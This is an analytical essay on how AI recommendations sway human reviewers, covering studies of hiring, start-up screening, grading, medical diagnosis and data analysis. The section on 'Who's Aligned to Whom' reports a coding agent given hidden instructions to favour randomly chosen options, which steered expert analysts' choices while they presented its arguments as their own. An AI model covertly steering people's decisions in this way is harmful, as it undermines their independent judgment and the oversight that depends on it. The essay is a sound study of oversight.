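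We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common these views are, but the views point to a problem with the fourth premise, that the reviewer has a reason to override the AI. In this experiment, the discriminatory AI was also the better predictor, so a reviewer who put her employer's results first had a reason to follow it. An organisation that wants her to protect applicants from discrimination has to tell her that this matters more than performance, and how much more.

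### When the combination was fairer

Earlier evidence shows that reviewers do not always copy an AI's bias. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment that gave online workers sets of eight short biographies with the names removed. In each set, four belonged to people in one occupation, such as paralegal, and four to people in another that is easily confused with it, such as attorney. Workers had to pick the four that matched the target occupation. Each choice had a right answer, so the researchers could measure bias as the gap between the share of matching women whom workers picked and the share of matching men.

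Some workers saw no AI recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model based on which words a biography contains, or from a model that chose at random. The table shows the gap in percentage points for three of the six occupations. A positive number means the gap was in women's favour.

| | Paralegal | Teacher | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | +10 | −6 |
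| Neural network alone | +11 | +3 | −7 |
| People shown the neural network | +3 | +2 | −3 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | +23 | +4 | −16 |
| People shown the bag-of-words model | +15 | +7 | −16 |

The most surprising result is in the paralegal column. People working alone and the neural network each favoured women by about ten points, but people who saw the network's recommendations favoured them by only three. People who saw the bag-of-words model's recommendations moved towards its bias instead, and for surgeons they matched it exactly.

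Workers followed the bag-of-words model more closely than the neural network, which may explain part of this. They accepted 70 to 81 percent of the bag-of-words model's wrong recommendations, depending on the occupation, compared with 50 to 66 percent of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model easier to understand, although workers saw only the models' recommendations. Workers using the bag-of-words model were also more accurate in all six occupations, so an employer would have had to choose between better matches with that model and a smaller gender gap with the neural network.

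The evidence that the AI reduced bias is weaker than it looks, because Peng and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether the AI had made it smaller. A drop in the gap from ten points to two may partly reflect chance. Random recommendations also seemed to reduce the bias for teachers, from ten points to three, so the reduction may not be due to the neural network.

In a more recent field study, Kaya and Bogers analysed recruiters' searches for candidates for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact. At the start of each search, AI software shows them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers compared how often men and women were selected relative to the qualified candidates of each gender.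 Recruiters working without the list treated the genders more equally than the AI did. Results were fairest when recruiters looked at the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

This is encouraging, and it concerns real recruiters at work over 27 months. But the comparison was not controlled, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start.

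It also does not show recruiters noticing a bias and correcting it. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so a recruiter could not easily see that a list contained too few women, but she could add people the AI had left out. The participants in the résumé experiment could not do this, and neither can a recruiter whose job is to approve or reject a list.

### What one reviewer can see

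The second premise of the argument for human review, that reviewers still judge well after seeing the recommendation, cannot be taken for granted when it comes to bias. Wilson and colleagues' participants treated the groups equally when they decided alone, but not when a biased AI advised them. Testing a firm's recruiters for prejudice before it buys an AI would therefore reveal little about how fair their decisions will be afterwards. The results from Peng and colleagues and from Jobindex show that the outcome depends on the system and on what reviewers can do with its output, so an employer has to measure the outcome in its own setup.

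A reviewer's ability to detect the bias depends partly on how many recommendations they see. An unbiased AI that picked two candidates at random from two White men and two Black men, all equally qualified, would choose both from the same group one time in three. A participant who saw the AI recommend both White men therefore had little reason to suspect bias. If it recommended only White men for three such vacancies in a row, an attentive recruiter might become suspicious, since the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 216.

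Moderate bias is much harder to spot. Wilson and colleagues found that, for high-status jobs, real models favoured White candidates in about 74 percent of the cases where they favoured either group, when 50 percent would be fair. A recruiter would have to tally the recommendations for roughly 30 vacancies to have a four-in-five chance of telling this bias apart from luck by the usual statistical standard. She would also need to know each candidate's race and be sure that the groups were equally qualified. In practice, the groups will differ somewhat, she will not keep a tally, and her colleagues will handle many of the vacancies. Even if she became convinced that the AI was biased, she would not know which recommendations to change.

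An employer that keeps records is better placed to detect bias. Legal scholars make the same point about proving discrimination in court. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes that discrimination against an individual may be hard to detect, while differences between groups are easier to see in aggregate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) adds that when an algorithm disadvantages a group, the data will show the disadvantage and its size. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias its users add or remove.

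The people who read the results of such monitoring can come to depend on software too. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people to audit models that rated employees' performance, using a tool that calculated differences between demographic groups. Participants often wanted to look into differences that the tool had not flagged. When it presented its findings as a list of detected biases, they tended to give the unflagged differences less attention, even though they could still open them.

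## How recommendations and their stated reasons change pass rates

An AI's recommendations can change how many cases pass a screening as well as which ones. Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment could not show a change in the number, because participants had to pick three of five candidates whatever the AI recommended. Many real screeners have no quota and judge each case separately, so their pass rate (the share of cases they let through) depends on how strict they are.

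A 2024 field experiment measured how an AI's recommendations affect that strictness, and whether written reasons add to the effect. It took place at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs yearly competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives the most detailed results. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), revises the conclusions.

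### Forty-eight health start-ups

Solve's staff normally reject about half of all entries in a first round, and outside judges read the rest. In the first round, a screener rejects any entry that fails one of five criteria: the entry must be complete, appropriate and intelligible; the project must have reached the prototype stage; it must address the competition's question; it must depend on technology; and it must be good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

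The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to a competition on health equity and had GPT-4, then a leading language model, answer the five questions about each. They recruited 228 screeners: 72 experts (Solve's own staff, judges and affiliates), 113 business students, and 43 members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families. Each person screened between 10 and 30 entries, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

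Screeners made some decisions with no recommendation on the screen. For others, they saw GPT-4's pass or fail verdict on each question, or the verdicts together with written reasons of around 200 words each. Every screener worked under two of these three conditions, in random order. In all three, including the control condition with no recommendations, screeners could open an AI-written summary of the entry. Screeners also knew that the recommendations came from an AI, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the advice.

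Screeners without recommendations passed 68 percent of entries. Those who saw only GPT-4's verdicts passed 62 percent, and those who also saw its reasons passed 57 percent. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries, or 42 percent. Verdicts alone therefore closed 23 percent of the gap between the unaided screeners' pass rate and GPT-4's, and verdicts with reasons closed 42 percent.

### Who chose the AI's pass rate

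The 42 percent depends on the researchers' choices as well as GPT-4's output. For each question, GPT-4 estimated the percentage likelihood that the entry deserved a "yes", and the researchers counted anything below 75 percent as a fail. They chose this threshold because Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries. Lane and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" and point out that the percentages are not true probabilities, only the model's learned way of expressing certainty. They had also instructed GPT-4 to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion.

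Suppose an entry scored 95 percent on four questions and 70 percent on whether it had a prototype. GPT-4 would have rated a prototype as more likely than not, but a screener who saw only the verdicts would have seen a fail. If the threshold had been 65 percent, she would have seen a pass based on the same scores.

Solve's screeners moved towards a strict AI, so the fall in their pass rate is not evidence that AI makes people stricter in general. The AI's "pass" verdicts also influenced screeners. A lower threshold would have produced more of these verdicts, and a low enough one might have raised the screeners' pass rate above 68 percent.

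This gives whoever sets the threshold considerable power over decisions that others formally make. Solve used this power for an openly stated purpose, since its staff could not keep up with the number of entries. A benefits agency that wanted to approve fewer claims could quietly raise the threshold and leave its caseworkers' instructions unchanged, and the caseworkers' names would still be on every refusal.

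### Which decisions changed

The overall pass rate obscures much of the AI's effect, because "pass" verdicts made screeners more likely to pass an entry and "fail" verdicts made them less likely to. When GPT-4 passed an entry, 78 percent of unaided screeners also passed it, compared with 88 percent in both AI conditions. When GPT-4 failed an entry, 38 percent of unaided screeners also failed it, compared with about 60 percent of those who saw only the verdict and 65 percent of those who also saw the reasons.

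Calculations from regression estimates that adjust for differences between entries show that "pass" verdicts raised the overall pass rate by nearly five percentage points. "Fail" verdicts lowered it by about 11 points without reasons and about 16 with them. Verdicts without reasons therefore changed at least 16 of every 100 decisions, but lowered the pass rate by only six or seven points because the changes partly offset each other.

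The 2025 abstract reports that screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to align with its recommendations, "especially when rejecting ideas". (This seems to mean percentage points, since agreement rose from 54 percent to 73 and 75 percent in the earlier tables.) GPT-4's rejections changed more decisions than its passes did, mainly because screeners disagreed with them more often to begin with. Unaided screeners disagreed with 62 percent of its "fail" verdicts and 22 percent of its "pass" verdicts. Screeners who saw the verdicts disagreed with 40 percent and 12 percent, a fall of about a third for "fail" and almost half for "pass", so the greater number of changed decisions doesn't mean that they found the rejections more convincing.

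Written reasons changed the pass rate for only one type of entry. In interviews, Solve's staff and regular screeners had described three of the five questions as objective: whether there is a prototype, whether the entry addresses the competition's question and whether it depends on technology. They considered the other two, whether the entry is intelligible and its overall quality, subjective. The table shows the percentage of entries that screeners passed.

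| GPT-4's verdict | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective question | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a subjective question | 76% | 56% | 44% |

Showing the AI's reasons along with its verdict lowered the pass rate by a further 12 percentage points for subjective failures but had no further effect for objective ones. Unaided screeners had rejected only 24 percent of the subjective failures, so the reasons had the most effect where people would have been least inclined to agree with the AI.

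One plausible explanation is that a screener can check a claim that there is no prototype against the applicant's description of the project's stage of development. When the AI argues that an entry isn't good enough, she has nothing comparable to check, so she has to judge the argument by how convincing it sounds. The 2025 paper supports this explanation, since Lane and colleagues found that agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the five questions.

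A model can write fluent, consistent reasons for a bad verdict, so neither quality shows that a verdict is right. GPT-4 produces its reasons and its scores through the same process of text generation, and Lane and colleagues describe the reasons as plausible narratives, which do not reveal how the model works internally.

The AI also affected the grounds on which screeners rejected entries. Of the entries GPT-4 had failed on subjective grounds, unaided screeners rejected roughly one in nine on such grounds. That rose to about one in three when screeners saw GPT-4's verdict, and to more than two in five when they also saw its reasons. Screeners who saw the AI's output therefore often gave its type of objection when rejecting applicants they would probably have passed on their own.

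Screeners took about the same time to decide in all three conditions, so any time they spent reading the AI's reasons must have come largely from time they would otherwise have spent on the entry.

### Experts and heavy clickers

Lane and colleagues report that the effects were consistent across experts and non-experts. That is a fair description of the overall pass rate, but the detailed estimates differ more between the two groups. When GPT-4 passed an entry and gave reasons, non-experts became 16 percentage points more likely to pass it and experts only three, and this gap between the groups was statistically significant. When GPT-4 failed an entry on subjective grounds without giving reasons, the pass rate fell by 23 points among non-experts and 12 among experts. This second gap could be due to chance, though a study with 72 experts could easily miss a real difference.

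Experts' pass rate on the subjective failures also fell, by 27 percentage points, when the recommendations came with reasons. But their expertise was in Solve's competitions, and the group included sponsors and affiliates as well as professional screeners.

In every session except the one with Solve's staff, the researchers also recorded mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners engaged with each entry. They conclude that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective failures overrode them more often, particularly when they were given the reasons. If so, employers could easily use clicks to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

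In the regression, unaided screeners who clicked more were less likely to pass the entries that GPT-4 had failed on objective grounds. The same was true, though less strongly, of screeners who saw the reasons, so the heavy clickers in that group did not override the AI more than the light clickers did. However, the heavy clickers' decisions were closer to those of unaided screeners who clicked equally often, which suggests that the AI made less difference to people who clicked a lot.

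On subjective failures, the pattern was the reverse. When screeners saw only the AI's verdict, its influence grew with the number of clicks. People who clicked more may have been searching for the fault the AI had found. Screeners also chose how much to click, so it is unclear whether clicking changed their minds or they clicked because they were already unsure.

### Did stricter mean better?

Solve's first round has no right answers to look up, so the researchers asked Solve judges to rate the entries' quality in a separate exercise. Each judge rated six of the 48 entries, chosen at random, on fit with the competition, innovativeness, feasibility and likely impact. An entry's score on each criterion was the average of its judges' ratings.

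If screeners are choosing well, the entries they pass should score higher than the ones they reject. The table shows that gap in rating points.

| Judges' rating | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

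On every rating, the gap between the averages for passed and rejected entries was wider with AI. Stricter screening alone is unlikely to explain this. A screener who only raises her standards will also reject some fairly good entries, which raises the average of both groups and doesn't necessarily widen the gap. The AI seems to have helped people tell better entries from worse ones.

The earlier paper concluded that screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts outperformed both those who also saw its reasons and those who worked without AI. The more cautious 2025 version concludes that both AI groups did better than the human-only group, and that adding reasons made screeners follow the AI more but did not improve quality over verdicts alone.

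These comparisons are less precise than one would expect from 3,002 decisions, because they rest on the scores of only 48 entries. The scores are also opinions, and weak evidence of whether a start-up will succeed. They are still a sensible standard for this round, which is meant to find entries that the judges will think worth reading. The regression also leaves out the quality of GPT-4's own choices, so it provides no comparison with the AI alone.

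The average also obscures a problem with entries that GPT-4 failed but the experts scored very highly. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi said that screeners overrode the verdict on these entries about 80 percent of the time when they saw only the verdict, and about 40 percent of the time when they also saw the reasons.

The reasons cut these catch rates in half but hardly changed the total number of overrides. Screeners overrode GPT-4 on 27 percent of entries when they saw only its verdicts and 25 percent when they also saw its reasons, so a manager who monitored overrides would have seen almost no difference. Overall quality could stay roughly level because the reasons also made screeners more willing to follow correct rejections.

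Ayoubi did not give the number of entries behind these percentages, but it must be small because GPT-4 rejected only 28 in all. The exact figures could be quite different in another competition. Lane and colleagues are rightly cautious, writing that reasons "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". This possibility matters because nobody looks again at a strong entry that a screener has rejected, whereas a weak entry that gets through only wastes some of a judge's time.

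### Advice on questions with no right answer

At Solve, researchers could at least compare decisions with the judges' scores. Some choices in professional work have no such standard, because two competent people could reasonably choose differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these choices themselves when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps.

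Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom* (2026), the paper behind that summary. Their 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what causes what. The task was data analysis rather than screening. Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or close it.

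On the way, they faced four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences, or their changes over time;
- whether to assess the service for all members or only for those enrolled;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

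Choices like these can decide the outcome. If the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare may rise while yield per unit of cost falls.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

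Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Because of the coin flip, this agreement rate is good evidence of influence. Whatever participants preferred, they would have matched a random option about half the time if they had ignored the agent. Suppose the agent settled a share *s* of the choices and participants made the rest independently, matching it on half of those by luck. Then:

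**s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72**

By this measure, the agent determined 72 percent of the choices. This is equivalent to the paper's finding that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them. This was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, so forming a view first gave them only limited protection against the agent's influence.

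The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a much weaker influence, shifting recommendations by 17 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). However, the final recommendation depended on the four earlier choices. The cooperative's board required a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent to extend the service, and those choices affected whether the estimate reached that level. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent had probably determined much of the final recommendation before participants reached it, even though it looked like the most important decision.

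### Influence without error

Both options in each of the four choices were defensible, so participants who followed the agent had no error to catch, as with the equally good candidates in the résumé experiment. The 86 percent therefore does not imply a catch rate of 14 percent. People might resist more when they care which option is chosen, and these participants had no connection to the cooperative and, as Wright notes, no farming experience.

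The agent seems to have reduced ordinary errors. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time also fell, from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that checked only for flaws would have good reason to be pleased with the agent, and would not discover that it was also making most of the discretionary choices.

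Participants' own accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. Asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright concludes that they were presenting Claude's analysis as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". The evidence doesn't establish that, because someone who finds an argument convincing can repeat it as her reason without mentioning where she heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along with the agent.

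The distinction may not matter much to anyone who has to rely on such accounts. A court or auditor reading a reviewer's written reasons will usually assume that they record her own thinking. In this experiment, a coin flip could have settled the question even when a participant gave a sensible explanation in their own name.

The experiment was small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither problem casts much doubt on an effect as large as 72 points. A more serious limit is that the researchers instructed the agent to take a side. An agent without that instruction might present both options evenly, and would then presumably have less influence.

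On the other hand, the coin flips gave different participants different advice, so the agent's preferences could not push the whole group in one direction. Analysts who all use the same model may all get the same advice. If ten teams then reach the same conclusion, it will look as though ten experts independently agree. Solve's normal procedure could have the same problem. Two people screen each entry separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If both have read the same persuasive reasons for rejecting an entry, they are less likely to disagree and therefore less likely to discuss it.

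## Whether it matters that the adviser is called an AI

Solve's screeners knew that the verdicts they saw came from an AI. They might have followed the same verdicts from a colleague just as readily, since people also defer to human advisers. A labelling experiment can separate deference to AI from deference to advice in general. Researchers give all participants the same recommendation, but tell some, chosen at random, that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a person. Since only the label differs between the groups, it must cause any systematic difference in how they use the recommendation.

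If the advice is correct, the same comparison can show whether people reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a colleague, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a labelling experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct.

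The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers graded work with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was three marks too harsh. Others graded work with only one correct part, for which the fair mark was 2, so it was three marks too lenient. In each case, the researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

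Each teacher then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one and called the difference the grading fairness gap. When the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. The table shows the average gap.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
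| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 marks, or 14 percent of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 marks, which gives the published figure of 22 percent.

That figure is easy to misread as the share of errors that teachers missed. The effect on marks is modest. Assuming no teacher gave a mark above 8, teachers raised the harsh mark to about 6.6 on average when they thought it was a colleague's and to 6.4 when they thought it was an AI's. Both groups removed roughly half of the error, although the checklist made the right answer fairly obvious.

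The AI label made no detectable difference for the lenient mark, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The evidence that the direction of the error matters comes from a combined analysis, in which the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.

However, teachers did not correct lenient errors well. They left about 1.8 of the three marks in place, although the paper's introduction describes them as sceptical of a lenient AI and able to "fully close the gap". Under both labels, they left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* also overstates the finding, since the teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was harsh.

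### What a group without advice would add

Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the work without seeing a suggestion, so their experiment can compare the two labels but cannot show how much harm the wrong suggested mark did.

If teachers who saw no suggested mark would have ended up 0.4 marks from the fair mark of 8, then the colleague's 5 added about one mark to the gap, and the AI label added only another 0.2 or 0.3. The main problem would be showing teachers a wrong mark at all, whoever it came from. But teachers might have ended up 1.4 marks away without any suggestion, because some are strict or do not give equal credit for each part. In that case, the colleague's mark had no effect on average, and only the AI's mark widened the gap.

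The human label can also affect the result, because teachers may be especially willing to overrule a colleague they consider too strict. If so, part of the 22 percent would reflect how they treat strict colleagues rather than special respect for AI.

The experiment was also very unlike normal marking. Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, no student received the mark, and the only incentive was a €0.50 charity donation. A teacher with a pile of ambiguous essays might rely on the AI more, or might trust her own judgment more because no checklist determines the mark.

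### Who deferred, and why

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between these groups could also be due to chance. This evidence does not yet justify assigning AI checking to older staff, but it does suggest that confidence with technology does not guarantee good oversight.

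In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests that teachers treated harsh and lenient marks differently because, when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, she said teachers had rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a human colleague.

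The researchers tried to reconcile these findings with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They attribute 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks to the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. The calculation multiplies two links: how the AI label changed the ratings, and how the ratings relate to the remaining gap. They report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, so the first link is negative. The product was positive, so the second link must be negative too. This means that teachers who thought the grader was more able must have corrected its mark more, whereas deferring to competence would have led them to correct it less.

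Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so the ratings may partly be justifications for the marks they had already given. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The evidence that teachers treated harsh AI marks differently is considerably better than the evidence for any explanation.

### Experiments in which the label made little difference

In an earlier experiment, doctors followed wrong advice about as often when it was labeled as coming from an AI as when it was labeled as coming from a radiologist. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some doctors were told that the advice came from "CHEST-AI" and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both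 advisers were described as having the same record of accuracy.

Doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, however it was labeled. Among radiologists, 28 percent accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28 percent rejected both. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, 42 percent accepted both and 17 percent rejected both.

The radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they were not detectably less likely to follow it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a similar experiment that used only correct advice, physicians rated the AI's advice as better than the human's. Doctors' ratings of AI advice therefore seem to be a poor guide to how they will use it.

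Gaube and colleagues also had no group that read the X-rays without advice. They reasoned that checking a suggested diagnosis is a different task from producing one, so it was more direct to give everyone advice and change only its source. This is a sensible way to study labels, but it doesn't show how many of these X-rays the doctors would have misread on their own.

In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

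Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice when it fits what one already believes. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. That can be reasonable when an officer has independent grounds for her view, because the AI's agreement is then further evidence. But a stereotype doesn't provide such grounds. A reviewer who relies on one will tend to catch the AI's errors when they contradict the stereotype and approve them when they confirm it, whether she thinks the adviser is an AI or a person.

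### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In the experiments on marking and X-rays, people saw the advice together with the case. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants answered first. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

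The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public. The public sample came from nine countries, including the United States, and was limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of rounds (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 percent (20 of 516).

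These percentages understate the risk from wrong advice, because the totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Military training may explain part of the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment cannot establish that. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's, so some of the public's switches may not have been automation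 bias in the strict sense.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, a pattern they call algorithm aversion. The rejection rates were 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for cadets.

This finding appears to come largely from how the researchers counted. They treated a participant as following the advice only if she switched her answer to match it. Roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, had correct advice, and the researchers recorded 229 rejections. Given the cadets' practice scores, most of their first answers in those rounds were probably right. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, saw that the AI's answer matched hers and kept it would count as having rejected the advice. The 44 percent is therefore not a usable estimate of aversion.

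In the experiment, members of the public switched answers in 12.1 percent of cases when the adviser was labelled an AI and 11.1 percent when it was labelled human. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cadets did switch more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5 percent of cases) than when they read that this was still in progress (4.6 percent).

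### Better evidence of aversion

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, provide clearer evidence that professionals can give an AI too little weight. They asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to estimate the probability that each of six hypothetical patients had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then estimated again after seeing either an AI's prediction or the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test that they use routinely.

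The researchers gave both tests the same accuracy. Each would be positive for 80 percent of patients with an infection and negative for 60 percent of those without one. But doctors changed their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI, and about a third of them practically ignored it.

How far the doctors should have moved is a matter of arithmetic. For a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection:

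- after a positive result, the probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 percent;
- after a negative result, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25 percent.

A negative result should therefore change the estimate more than a positive one. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick, but they gave the AI's positive results about the right weight and its negative results too little. As a result, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

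This is still not strictly aversion, because the alternative to the AI was a familiar test rather than a colleague. Some doctors said they did not understand how the AI turned data into a prediction, and they might have been just as wary of a new chemical test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the problem is not limited to Danish doctors or this disease.

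### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things.

| | Answered before seeing advice? | AI compared with | Effect of AI as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | No | Colleague | Less correction of harsh marks, no clear effect on lenient ones |
| Gaube and colleagues | No | Radiologist | No clear effect on diagnoses |
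| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | Human analyst | No clear effect on switching |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Dipstick test | Estimates changed 41% less |

Every suggested mark in the teachers' experiment was wrong, so it could detect too much deference but not the rejection of good advice. The Danish experiment measured how far people moved from a first estimate, so it is well suited to detecting advice that they failed to use. Members of the same profession could ignore an AI's correct advice on some cases and accept its mistakes on others.

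Answering first may also help people keep a correct judgment, but these experiments cannot show how much, because none tested both orders and their tasks differed too much to compare results between them.

The form of the answer also affects whether a study detects a small effect. A teacher can move a mark partway, so an average difference of 0.3 will show up on a ten-point scale. A doctor who has to accept or reject a diagnosis may be swayed just as slightly and still give the same answer. With 265 doctors and only two wrong suggestions each, Gaube and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect.

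Finally, a mark can be too harsh or too lenient, while the wrong diagnoses had no such common direction. If an AI label makes people more accepting of some errors and less accepting of others, an average over all errors may show no effect. The Danish doctors also treated the AI's two answers differently, discounting its all-clear but not its warning. People may take an AI more seriously when it finds fault than when it reassures them, but two experiments with different comparisons are only enough to make that a hypothesis worth testing.

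### What happens to the pass rate

Reviewers can lower the pass rate even when an AI's errors are balanced, if they correct its wrongful rejections less often than its wrongful passes. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 applicants, wrongly rejecting 100 and wrongly passing 100. These errors cancel out, so the AI passes the right number of applicants, although 100 of them should have been rejected.

Suppose also that reviewers leave the correct decisions alone. If they believe that a colleague made the recommendations, they correct half of each kind of error, and the pass rate stays correct. If they believe that an AI made them, they still correct 50 of the wrong passes but only 40 of the wrong rejections. As a result, ten additional qualified applicants are rejected, and the pass rate falls by one percentage point.

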